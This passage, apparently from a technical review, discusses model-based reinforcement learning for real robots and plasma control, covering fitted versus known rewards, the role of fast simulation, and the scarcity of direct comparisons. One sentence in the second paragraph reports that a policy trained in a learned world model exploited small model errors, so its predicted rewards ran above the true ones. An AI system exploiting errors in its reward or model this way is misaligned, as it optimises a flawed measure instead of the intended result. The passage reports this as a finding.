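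The survey by Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues takes a similar view. It lists complex robots, prior knowledge that works across tasks, and computing time as the main challenges for learning in a few trials, and does not include unknown rewards among them. Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret worked on both publications, so the two views are not independent.

Another difficulty is that a robot's motion changes abruptly when a foot lands, which makes it hard to calculate how a small change in the policy affects later steps. *Robotic World Model* (2025) compared ways of training walking robots in learned models. A method that followed gradients through the model, as PILCO does, failed to converge and produced unstable behavior. A method based on PPO worked, and its policies ran on a real four-legged robot and a real humanoid. Early in training, the predicted rewards were higher than the true ones because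 the policy exploited small errors in the model.

Many newer systems also learn from images. SkyDreamer's gate outlines contain 4,096 pixels each, and HIL-SERL uses several larger color images. PILCO predicts each state variable with a separate Gaussian process, which would be impractical for every pixel. Neural networks can compress the images into a hidden state, but the planner may then need a fitted reward, as MuZero's does.

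Fast simulation has probably mattered at least as much. PILCO's main advantage is that it needs few real trials, which is less valuable when a simulator can produce experience quickly. The TCV project ran 5,000 simulations in parallel and usually finished training in one to three days. For MonoRace, average lap times in simulation closely matched real ones. Model-based policy search was better suited to plasma rotation, where experiments were expensive, there were no accurate simulators, and thousands of old recordings were available.

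### The shortage of direct comparisons

The best test would train the same algorithm on the same machine and data, once with a known reward and once with a fitted one. Such comparisons are rare, especially for model-based policy search on real machines. Sonker and colleagues compared 13 algorithms for controlling plasma rotation, but judged them all by the same tracking error. HIL-SERL's main comparison is with imitation learning, which doesn't use a reward.

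The closest evidence comes from the drawer task, where a programmed signal did better than learned reward models, and from the early work on human preferences, where results varied by task. Neither tested a PILCO-style method. The Black-DROPS experiment with a hidden reward used a real robot arm, but its reward was easy to fit.

Papers about working systems are also a biased sample, because they describe projects that found a usable reward. Readers can't tell from them how many other projects failed, or never started, because nobody could write or measure a suitable reward. Luo and colleagues name the need for accurate reward functions as one of the obstacles to reinforcement learning on real robots, alongside the amount of data and unstable training.
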